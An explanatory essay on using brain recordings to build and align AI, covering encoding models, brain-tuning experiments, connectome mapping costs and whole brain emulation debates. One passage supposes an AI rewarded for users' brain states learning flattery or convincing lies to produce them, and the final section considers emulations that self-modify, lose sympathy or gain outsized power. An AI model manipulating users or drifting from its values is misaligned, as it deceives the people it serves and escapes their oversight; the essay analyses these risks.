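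The researchers feed the same stories into an existing speech model and save the numbers that its internal layers produce. These numbers, called features, describe the sound at each moment. Blood flow responds several seconds late, so the researchers match each brain image with features from the preceding 10 seconds. They then predict each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the features, choosing the weights w that minimise

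Σₜ (yₜ − w·xₜ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yₜ is the voxel's response in image t, and xₜ is the list of features for that image. The squared differences measure the prediction error. The term with λ penalises large weights, because a model with thousands of features would otherwise fit the noise in the scan. Statisticians call this method ridge regression.

To test the model, the researchers predict responses to a story they left out of training and correlate the predictions with the real scans. They divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any model could reach given how much a person's response varies when the same story is repeated. A voxel with a correlation of 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.6 would score 0.5.

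Meta has built the best-known large encoding models. The first, described in *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), combined text, sound and video and won an international competition for predicting brain responses to films. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, TRIBE v2, and uses 1,118 hours of fMRI from 720 people. Meta trained the model on only 25 of these people, who supplied 452 hours, and kept the other 695 for testing.

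On the test dataset with the clearest signal, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the group's average response, which accounts for only 16% of the variation. This was twice the correlation between the median participant's own scan and the group average, partly because each scan contains noise that averaging removes. When the team adjusted the model using up to an hour of a new person's data, it predicted that person's responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained from scratch. Accuracy kept rising with more data, but only with the logarithm of the hours, so each equal gain requires multiplying the hours of scanning by the same factor.

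Smaller groups can compete. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) trained a speech encoder on brain recordings from six people watching the television series *Friends* and tested it on 324 others. The encoder predicted group responses to speech better than TRIBE v2, a model about 80 times larger, although TRIBE v2 ran without the video it was designed to use. Ten minutes of scanning was enough to adapt the encoder to a new person.

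### Adding brain data to the loss

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how badly it is doing. In Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, the loss has two parts:

L = L_task + α L_similarity

L_task measures the network's errors on its ordinary task, such as naming the object in a photograph. L_similarity measures how far the network's internal representations differ from those in a brain, and α sets how much that difference counts. The brain data have no effect if α is 0, but if α is very large, the network matches the brain at the expense of its ordinary task.

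The network's units do not have to match particular neurons. Li and colleagues instead compare pairs of images. If two images produce similar patterns of activity in the brain, they should also do so in the network. For each pair, the penalty is

L_similarity = [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_brain)]²

Each S is a similarity between −1 and 1, and arctanh stretches the scale near its ends. Suppose the brain's similarity for two photographs is 0.6 and the network's is 0.2. The penalty is then (0.693 − 0.203)², or about 0.24, and training pushes the network to represent the two photographs more similarly.

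Language researchers often use a simpler method. Moussa and colleagues took an already trained speech model, added a layer that predicts fMRI responses, and trained both to reduce the prediction error. They call this brain-tuning. The training loss has no separate term for task performance, so they had to check afterwards that the model had not lost its original abilities.

### Results in vision

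Li and colleagues showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. They used the results to train a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The network classified about 50% of the noisiest pictures correctly, compared with 20% for an ordinary network, and lost only a little accuracy on clean ones. The raw recordings did not give the same improvement, so the team had to fit an encoding model to the mouse data first and use its cleaner predictions as the training target.

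Monkey recordings have produced similar gains. Mineault and colleagues list an experiment in which recordings from 188 neurons in a higher visual area raised a network's accuracy by about 10 to 21% under adversarial attack (small changes to an image meant to fool the network). Pirlot (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, also used monkey data and found improvements in both accuracy on ordinary images and resistance to attack.

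A later experiment casts doubt on how much of this benefit comes from the brain. In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) found that the mouse-based similarities correlated at 0.83 with a simple comparison of the images' pixels. They replaced the brain data with a version of the pixel comparison that ignored all but the strongest similarities, and obtained the same robustness. Both versions also failed against the same type of attack. The mouse recordings led researchers to a useful training method, but it works without them. Recordings from higher brain areas might contribute more, since those areas' responses depend less directly on pixels.

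### Results in language and moral judgement

Brain-tuning made two of three speech models about 30% better at predicting new recordings from the brain's language regions. Moussa and colleagues found that it also improved performance on tasks such as recognising speech and identifying types of sentence. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the audio removed these gains, which shows that the models had learned something from the brain responses themselves.

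Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, then trained a speech model on combined brain recordings from three people, who had each listened for about 16 hours. The tuned model needed only a fifth as much data to predict a new person's responses as well as the original model did, and with all the data its predictions were up to 50% better. Tuning on slow fMRI can also improve predictions of fast signals from electrodes on the brain's surface, according to *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026). This makes it less likely that the models are just learning quirks of the scanner.

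However, Moussa and Toneva also tuned a speech model on the internal representations of Llama 2, a text model from 2023. With enough scanning, brain-tuning improved performance on language tasks as much as this did, but no more. A text model can supply knowledge of meaning that a speech model lacks, without a brain scanner.

In the experiment closest to AI safety, *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tuned language models on fMRI scans of people judging whether actions were wrong. This did not reliably improve the models' moral judgements, or even their resemblance to the brain. For the largest model, the average correlation with brain activity rose from 0.271 to 0.273 after training on moral questions and scans together. Mineault and colleagues suggest there was too little data, which is plausible, but a null result gives no reason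 to expect that more data would help.

### The safety case

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* is the most detailed argument that neuroscience could reduce the dangers of AI. Mineault and colleagues evaluate seven proposals, five of which depend heavily on measurements of brains:

| Proposal | What it is meant to fix | Weakness the roadmap identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Model the sensory systems | Failures on unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs | Existing defences work better so far, and extending the models to humans is speculative |
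| Model a brain and body together, from neural activity and behaviour | Several problems at once, by imitating how people act safely | A copy can misbehave if it has details wrong or meets new conditions |
| Simulate the brain in biophysical detail | Several problems at once, by reproducing a human mind | Probably many years away, and wasteful of computing power |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Misunderstood instructions and poor robustness | Recordings are noisy and expensive, and no one has shown a direct safety benefit |
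| Infer what the brain is trying to maximise | Goals that differ from what people want | Human drives include aggression and power-seeking, which designers would have to leave out |

The other two proposals, better models of human reasoning and neuroscience methods for inspecting AI systems, rely less on new recordings.

Mineault and colleagues used a simulation to test whether imitating the brain could make AI more robust. They trained one network to resist attacks, as a stand-in for the brain, and had a second network imitate it. With little training data, the second network was right 45% of the time under attack when it learned only the correct answers, and 62% when it also matched the first network's internal activity. Adversarial training, which simply shows a network examples of attacks, reached 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point. In a further test with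 photographs, noise in the imitated activity reduced the benefit, and enough noise removed it.

They conclude that brain data offer a "rather narrow direct path" to robustness, and put more hope in understanding why brains are robust. They also criticise earlier experiments for comparing networks trained on brain data with undefended networks instead of networks with the best available defences. This is a serious problem for the vision results, because a developer worried about attacks would already use those defences.

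### What recordings could add to text and behaviour

The argument for fine-tuning on brain data is stronger where behaviour reveals little. A driver who swerves to avoid a child can't explain each step of the decision, and a person who tells a flattering lie may not admit it. Mineault and colleagues propose using brain activity for process supervision, in which a model learns from the steps leading to an answer as well as the answer itself. The recordings might show how people weigh a moral choice even when their stated reasons are incomplete or false.

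Noise makes it difficult to train AI on brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues think useful recordings would need at least tens of hours per person, and ideally hundreds. All the fMRI data Meta assembled for TRIBE v2 comes to about a six-hundredth of the 680,000 hours of audio OpenAI used to train its Whisper speech model. A capable model may also learn to ignore a noisy signal. *The Capacity of Thought* (2026) reports that a small Llama model, given fMRI data to reconstruct what people had heard, relied on its ability to predict text instead. Such a system can appear to read the brain unless researchers also test it without the brain data.

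Mineault and colleagues compare information rates to judge whether brain recordings could ever be worth their cost. They cite estimates of 39 bits per second for speech and about 10 for a wide range of other behaviour. Reported decoding rates are about 7 bits per second for text from fMRI and 9 to 13 for speech from implants. This comparison overstates the value of brain data, because the decoding rates measure how quickly a decoder recovers words or choices that a person could usually have expressed anyway. A recording with a high rate could contain nothing new, while a few bits about whether someone was sincere might be valuable.

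Mineault and colleagues therefore want researchers to find a task on which brain data work better than behavioural data before anyone pays for large-scale recording. A fair test would train one model on brain scans and another on as many human ratings as the same money could buy. For most tasks the ratings would probably work better, since thousands of people can supply them online.

### Safety gains and capability gains

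Most of the measured benefits are improvements in capability. Pirlot's networks classified images more accurately, and brain-tuned speech models performed better on measures of understanding. Robustness is useful for safety, but it also makes a product easier to sell and lets companies use AI in more places. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, but people with other priorities could use the same recordings and software. In *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), Meta lists better AI systems among the uses it hopes for.

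Neither effect currently seems large. The speech models in these experiments have about 90 million adjustable weights, far fewer than leading language models. Tuning them on Llama 2's internal representations also improved their performance on language tasks as much as tuning them on brain data did. Brain recordings would improve AI capabilities more if they contained skills that people never write down, as Donoso expects.

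The safety case also has a gap that more data would not close, because the similarity term rewards a system for representing the world as people do, not for wanting what they want. A swindler can understand a victim's feelings very well and still exploit them. Even if Karpov's experiment had worked, it would have shown only that a model could represent moral judgements as humans do, not that it would act on them. Brain data are therefore more promising for preventing misunderstandings than for preventing an AI from knowingly pursuing harmful goals.

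### Neural democratisation

Brain recordings could also change who builds AI. In *The neural democratisation of AI*, Bain and McCay (2023) argue that brain-computer interfaces would produce far more data about the brain as they spread into games, wellness products and workplaces. This data could help scientists discover how the brain organises neurons to think. Engineers could then build AI that learns from less data and uses less power, and smaller companies could challenge the few that dominate the field.

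Like any large fall in the cost of AI, this could make oversight harder, but Bain and McCay point out that no single company would have as much power to lobby against regulation. They acknowledge weak points in their thesis. Human intelligence may depend mainly on the brain's enormous number of connections, in which case AI would need larger networks and more money. Large companies could also buy successful rivals. In a summary of the idea for an Australian safety conference, McCay (2026) still treats it as an open question whether neurotechnology will fundamentally advance AI.

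The weakest step is inferring the brain's algorithms from consumer data. Headsets worn at work or while gaming mostly use EEG, which reveals little about how neural circuits compute. The companies selling them would also own much of the data, which could concentrate power instead of spreading it. So far, encoding models give more reason to expect power to spread, since Meta released TRIBE v2's weights and a small academic team outperformed it on speech using public recordings.

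### Rewarding an AI for changing brain states

Training an AI on existing brain recordings gives it no incentive to manipulate people, because its outputs can't change the recordings. Developers would create that incentive if they rewarded an AI for producing a chosen brain state in its users. If the reward were for brain activity that usually accompanies trust, the AI could earn it by being reliable, but flattery or a convincing lie might work faster. Training on people's ratings already creates this incentive. Using brain signals would make the manipulation harder to resist, because users can't withhold a neural response as easily as a rating.

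Such a system could work without scanning its users. An AI could test thousands of messages on an encoding model, used as a simulated audience, and keep those with the strongest predicted effect. Some would score well only because of errors in the model and have no effect on real people. Others might work, and researchers already design stimuli to drive particular brain responses.

Current encoding models do not seem very useful for this. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) used Meta's first TRIBE model to predict the overall strength of the brain's response during each second of the first minute of online videos. The predicted strength did not indicate which moments viewers replayed. The measure was crude, and one fitted to individual viewers might do better. But a video company already collects replay data at almost no cost, so a brain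 model would have to be more useful than that data.

Live recording would create a closer feedback loop between a person and an AI. McCay cites a 2026 experiment in which EEG signals changed how much attention a transformer gave to different words. If the system's output then affects the user's EEG, the user and the system can influence each other. This could help an assistant notice when the user is confused and explain itself better. But if the assistant were rewarded for keeping the user calm or engaged, it could use the same signals to learn which words produce that state, whether or not they are true.

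## Mapping brains and running them on computers

An encoding model can predict a brain's responses without reproducing the cells that generate them, whereas whole brain emulation would reproduce those cells. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's output by any means, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably make up an answer to a question about a childhood event that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. No one has yet emulated any animal's whole brain in this sense, including a worm's.

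### From tissue to a running model

Ideally, researchers first record the activity of a living animal's neurons while it behaves, so that they can later use the recordings to set the model's parameters and test its predictions. They then kill the animal, preserve its brain and image it by electron or expansion microscopy.

The software that traces the neurons sometimes splits one into several pieces or merges two into one, which gives each cell the other's connections. Proofreaders correct these errors by hand. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the time at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron. A mouse neuron is much larger and has more branches, and can take 40 hours or more.

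A computer can't run the finished connectome until someone gives each cell a rule for turning input into output. Modellers must decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets, how strongly each synapse acts and how quickly the cell recovers after firing. The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage. More detailed models divide it into compartments and calculate the flow of charged particles through its membrane. These models can have millions of adjustable parameters per neuron, and experimenters have measured only a few of them in most cells.

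The modellers then connect the network to a simulated body, so that its output moves the body and the movement changes what the network senses. Finally, they test the model against the animal. A good test uses behaviour or brain activity that they did not use to build the model. It also includes interventions, such as silencing a neuron, because many different sets of numbers can reproduce the same passive recording.

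### What a connectome leaves out

A connectome includes the results of past learning but not the rules of plasticity, so a model built from it alone can't learn anything new.

It also omits most chemical signalling outside synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells not connected to the releasing neuron by a synapse. Some take effect within seconds and others over hours. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons.

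Gene expression, meaning which genes a cell is using, determines which receptors and membrane channels a neuron has. The neurotransmitter glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly neuron, and an electron microscope image of the synapse does not show which. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, appear in the images, but most models omit them. Expansion microscopy could supply some of this detail, but no one knows how much of it a faithful emulation needs.

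### A working model of the fruit fly's brain

The best evidence that wiring alone can predict behaviour comes from the fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one female. The map, called FlyWire, contains 139,255 neurons and assigns 54.5 million of the brain's roughly 130 million synapses to pairs of identified cells. It began as 21 million images, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that proofreading took 33 person-years, or about half an hour per neuron.

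FlyWire and an earlier partial map of another fly largely agree on the strong connections where they overlap, so a map of one fly is useful for studying others. The mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, varies much more between flies. A standard map may therefore be least reliable for the circuits that make one animal's memories different from another's.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built their model of feeding and grooming from an earlier version of FlyWire. It lacked about 11,000 neurons, most of them light-sensing cells, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. Every neuron in the model follows the same "leaky integrate-and-fire" equation:

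dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage and V_rest is its resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV). T is 20 milliseconds and sets how quickly the voltage responds. The variable g represents recent input from other neurons. Without input, g is 0 and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value. When an upstream neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two cells if the upstream neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The change then fades within a few milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

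Suppose one neuron makes 100 excitatory synapses onto another that is at rest. A single spike in the first neuron raises g by 27.5 mV, but g fades faster than the voltage can follow, so the second neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, less than the 7 mV it needs to fire. Two such inputs arriving together would raise it by about 8.7 mV, enough to make it fire.

The researchers set the model's one adjustable number, the 0.275 mV per synapse, so that a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The other values came from the map, from software that predicts neurotransmitters or from earlier work on flies.

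The model's 91% accuracy refers to predictions such as whether a cell responds to sugar or whether activating it makes the fly extend its proboscis. It does not measure how closely the simulated spikes match real ones, and Shiu and colleagues think the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong. Many of the predictions were also easy. In a test of 106 cell types, activating 92 of them did not make the fly extend its proboscis, so a model that always predicted no extension would have been right 87% of the time. The real model scored 95% and identified 10 of the 14 types that did cause extension. Excluding this test, its accuracy was 84%.

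A control experiment gives stronger evidence. With the real wiring, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, although earlier work had suggested they attract flies to low concentrations of salt. Experiments on live flies confirmed the prediction.

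The model's simulated neurons stay silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a resting cell has no effect. As a result, the model missed a feeding neuron that probably works by releasing other cells from inhibition. It also missed another that probably relies on neuropeptides. The model's accuracy also depends on assuming that glutamate always inhibits. Treating glutamate as excitatory raised the false positive rate in the test of 106 cell types from 1% to 16%.

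### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a simulated fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. Eon's Michael Andregg, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy. Shiu and colleagues had reported the same figure in 2024 for predictions from a model without a body, so it is little evidence of how accurately the new fly moved.

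Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), explains what drove the virtual fly's movements. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converted events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons and updated the brain model. It then read the output of a few cells, mostly descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two pairs controlled steering, another type set the walking speed, and the motor neuron MN9 triggered feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned the steering and speed signals into leg movements.

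The connectome model therefore influenced when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but it did not compute the movements needed to walk. Eon's team set by hand how much a neuron's activity changed the fly's turning speed. A separate model of the visual system fed signals into the brain, but Eon calls them "decorative" because they had little effect on behaviour. The fly also had no hunger and could not learn.

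Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The approach is a reasonable way to test a brain model in a body. But a real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and a viewer can't tell how much of the lifelike movement came from the connectome and how much from the trained controllers. Running the same body with shuffled wiring would help to separate the two contributions.

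The Decoder reported the news under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Kenneth Hayworth, a connectomics researcher who has long advocated preserving brains for eventual uploading, called the video misleading. He argued that researchers still lack measurements of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and that truly uploading a fly is probably years to decades away. In its technical account, which is much more cautious than its announcement, Eon concedes that the demonstration does not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's full behaviour. On this evidence, "upload" is the wrong word, because the model lacks most of what would make it behave like a particular fly, including that fly's memories and internal state.

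In September 2026 a team led by the Janelia Research Campus filled one of the gaps by publishing a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which helps turn the brain's commands into movement. Modellers could use it to replace some of the hand-made links in a simulation like Eon's, but they would still need to find out how the mapped cells respond and how their connections change.

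### The worm after forty years

Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and have since mapped about ten more worms, but no model reproduces the animal's full range of behaviour. John White and colleagues took 15 years to produce the first map, which combined sections from five animals, and spent much of that time tracing neurons on printed images with coloured pens. Schons's online guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 acknowledges the common objection that without a convincing digital worm there is little hope of emulating anything bigger.

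The worm is hard to simulate partly because its wiring doesn't reliably show how its neurons affect one another. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons one by one and recorded how others in the head responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from those expected from the wiring, largely because of chemicals released outside synapses. No simulation yet includes the worm's neuropeptides, which are one type of these chemicals. Many of the worm's neurons also signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so the simple equation that works for fly feeding fits them poorly. The wiring also varies more than it once seemed to, and as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

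The volunteer project OpenWorm began building a simulated worm in 2011. Its model can crawl, but the simulated neurons drive the body without receiving feedback from it. BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, includes that feedback and can zigzag towards a chemical attractant. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, and the developers checked the electrical behaviour of only five against recordings from real cells.

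Another group trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 worms, without modelling its biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds at most. By extrapolation, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

Data on the worm are still poor. No one has recorded more than about half of its neurons at once, partly because its soft body keeps bending and its head moves too fast for software to follow every cell. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed systematically stimulating every neuron to learn how it responds to input, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. The worm is strong evidence that a wiring diagram alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that emulation would fail with better data, since no one has collected those data.

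The fly model seems more successful than the worm models partly because Shiu and colleagues aimed for less. It predicts which cells take part in a few reflexes, whereas critics of the worm models want a model of the whole animal. By that standard, researchers have not emulated the fly either.

### What it would cost to map a mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. The largest piece of a mouse's brain that researchers have mapped in dense detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of them.

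According to Schons, the research charity Wellcome estimated in 2023 that a complete map would cost $200-300 million for imaging, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, and $7-21 billion for proofreading. The whole project could take 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, adapted Wellcome's figures and added $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons automatically.

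Dividing $7-21 billion by 70 million gives a proofreading cost of $100 to $300 per neuron. At that rate, proofreading the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to $26 trillion. The upper figure is close to the annual output of the US economy.

Even these figures may be low. Wellcome puts the work for a mouse at about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron, whereas Schons gives 40 hours for a mouse neuron. He puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, which would bring the total for a mouse to $70 billion. The time estimates probably differ because they assume different levels of human checking for each cell, but under either one, mapping a human brain with these methods is infeasible.

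### How the estimate fell to $100 million

Schons now thinks that a mouse map could take about five years and $100 million. Three developments account for most of the change.

The first is better expansion microscopy. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details much closer together than 200 nanometres, while electron microscopes can resolve the 10 or 20 nanometres needed to trace the finest branches. Chemists can now enlarge tissue about 20 times in each direction, so two points that were 10 nanometres apart become 200 nanometres apart, and a much cheaper light microscope can distinguish them.

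E11 Bio's protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. The researchers deliver genes that cause each cell to make its own random combination of marker proteins, then stain the proteins one after another. With 20 markers, each present or absent, there are about a million combinations. If a branch disappears in a damaged section, software can look for the same combination on the other side of the gap. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus in which barcodes made automatic tracing of labelled cells about eight times more accurate. The sample was only about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain, and labelling every cell in a whole brain will be much harder.

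The third development is AI that checks its own tracing. Google's PATHFINDER learned from thousands of verified neurons how real cells branch and curve, and it rejects joins that would produce implausible shapes. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. With that reduction, the proofreading in Wellcome's estimate would cost between $90 million and $260 million. PATHFINDER alone could therefore bring the whole project down to $100 million only if the true proofreading cost were at the bottom of that range and imaging were almost free. The new estimate depends on combining these methods at a scale no one has tried.

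Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems more realistic. In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) also thought that a mouse map might be possible soon. Hayworth expects it to take a decade or more. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to prepare for a complete map by 2033. Januszewski and Jain, who work on PATHFINDER, say that even a fly map still takes years of human checking.

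At $100 million for 70 million neurons, a map costs about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion, which is a large sum but no longer an absurd one for a rich government. Storage would still be a serious problem. Images of a human brain at this resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), although AI compression can shrink such data by up to 128 times.

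### Why a human-sized simulation is not an emulation

Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, so the five or so minutes of brain activity it covered would have taken about ten hours to run.

The Fudan team had no map of those neurons, so they extrapolated the connections from a magnetic resonance scan of one of the researchers. Such a scan is far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real neuron has. The simulation was a useful test of computing, but because the connections were largely guesswork, it could not contain the scanned researcher's memories and could reproduce that person's behaviour only by chance.

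More computing power would not fix this, because modellers mainly lack the measurements they need to set their models' parameters. The Human Brain Project, which inherited some of the aims of an earlier Swiss effort to simulate a rodent's brain, received roughly €1 billion over a decade and produced useful tools and data, but fell short of several of its original goals. According to Schons, simulating a mouse brain with the simplest model neurons would take about 20 modern GPUs, and even 1980s hardware could have simulated a worm's nervous system. Large simulations do also face an engineering problem, since processors spend most of their time moving data instead of calculating.

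### What emulation still needs

The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (Zanichelli et al.) concludes that because researchers can't record every neuron in a mouse or human brain, they will have to model it by inferring how cells behave from their structure and molecules. No one has shown that this works, even in a small animal.

Learning to do it requires recordings and a map from the same animal, and such pairs are rare. The best pair so far comes from a larval zebrafish. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons, perhaps 70 to 80% of them, while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, and then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Google and its partners have released a preliminary version of the combined data, and a fully proofread map is still to come.

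The field also has no agreed test for a successful emulation. Predicting the next second of brain activity is too easy a test, because activity often changes slowly and a network can learn the pattern without reproducing its cause. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that include behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference. They propose using worms, flies and fish to find out which biological details improve a model, before anyone pays to collect those details from a mouse. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

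Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years, if funders provide about $100 million. A convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he allows for another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human emulation a few decades away. These are guesses by people who want the field to grow, and the later dates depend on inferring a brain's activity from its structure, which may not work.

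AI could shorten the schedule, as it already has for tracing. Schons doubts that it will speed up every stage, because technicians must still stain, expand and scan physical tissue. One slow step holds up the rest. He expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains. It would work like a generic human brain, without any particular person's memories. Copying an individual would take further advances.

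## Whether copying the brain would make AI safer or more dangerous

Even if a human emulation is decades away, research towards one could change existential risk much sooner, because it produces brain maps, neuron models and learning rules that AI developers can use. People who worry about AI disagree about whether to support this research. Many think a finished emulation would be safer than other kinds of AGI, but they disagree about what the research would produce along the way and who would use the results.

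### Why a copied person might be a safer AGI

AI researchers call a system aligned if its goals match what people want. Emulation might achieve this without anyone having to define human values, because a faithful copy of a considerate person would care about the same things as the original. This idea had wide support among early AI safety researchers. In an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI, according to Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*

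Even opponents of emulation research accept much of this. In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Benson-Tilsen (2026) expects that an emulated person could become more intelligent by modifying their own software, and might then find a way to protect humanity from unsafe AI. One reader commenting on the post adds that progress in emulation would be easier to check than progress in alignment. Ordinary scientists can compare an emulated mouse with a real one, but they have no similar test of whether an AI will stay benign once it is more capable than they are.

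Bostrom was less hopeful in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he pointed out that people know how humans behave but not how a modified emulation would behave. A copy might also be accurate enough to do paid work without having the values of the person it was copied from. Human nature is a doubtful template too, since people are often not very nice.

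A brain copy good enough to be useful could still be far from decent. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical analysis, notes that common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, that sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory, and that changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. If an emulation's rules of plasticity were slightly wrong, it might change in similar ways as it ran. The analysis warns that the result could be someone "effectively drunk or insane".

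### Copying, self-modification and power

A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be in a situation no person has faced, because whoever controlled the software could duplicate it, speed it up or restart it from an earlier state. They could also try to improve it without understanding it, by making a thousand copies, altering each one at random, keeping the copy that did best on a test of reasoning and repeating the process. After many rounds, the resulting copy might be brilliant but have lost its sympathy for other people, and a reasoning test would not detect that loss.

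An emulation might make such changes to itself. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that it could accidentally damage its values, or that power could corrupt it, since it would be very capable and cut off from the rest of humanity. He thinks the risk would probably be worth taking, but only because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity by default. Someone who thought the chance of that was one in twenty would have much less reason to take that risk. Another reader objects that enhanced emulations would create extreme inequality, and that powerful groups have rarely treated weaker ones well.

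The cost of computing would limit these dangers at first, because an emulation would cost far more to employ than a person. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. It would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour and run at most about five times as fast as a person. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. At the central estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulation of one would cost 40 to 200 times as much for the same work, depending on its speed.

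### Slower computers, stored scans and stolen processors

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers make the necessary advances. They think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would still be slower and its effects would be more gradual.

This is because the longer researchers take to produce a working emulation, the more copies its owners could run immediately. By the same hardware estimates, the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 18 million H100s, could run 900 emulations if each needs 20,000 H100s. The equivalent of 100 million H100s forecast for the end of 2027 could run 5,000.

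Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. A collection of scans would then be ready when the models worked, so there would be more emulations at the start. These emulations could come from many different people, which might make it harder for one person's copies to dominate.

Current research seems to be heading that way, since brain maps are advancing faster than knowledge of how the mapped cells behave. But *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes Bostrom's point that the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling advance affects how much warning people get. If scans and fast computers already exist, one advance in modelling could produce many emulations with little notice. Scanning early would therefore work against the gradual arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg want.

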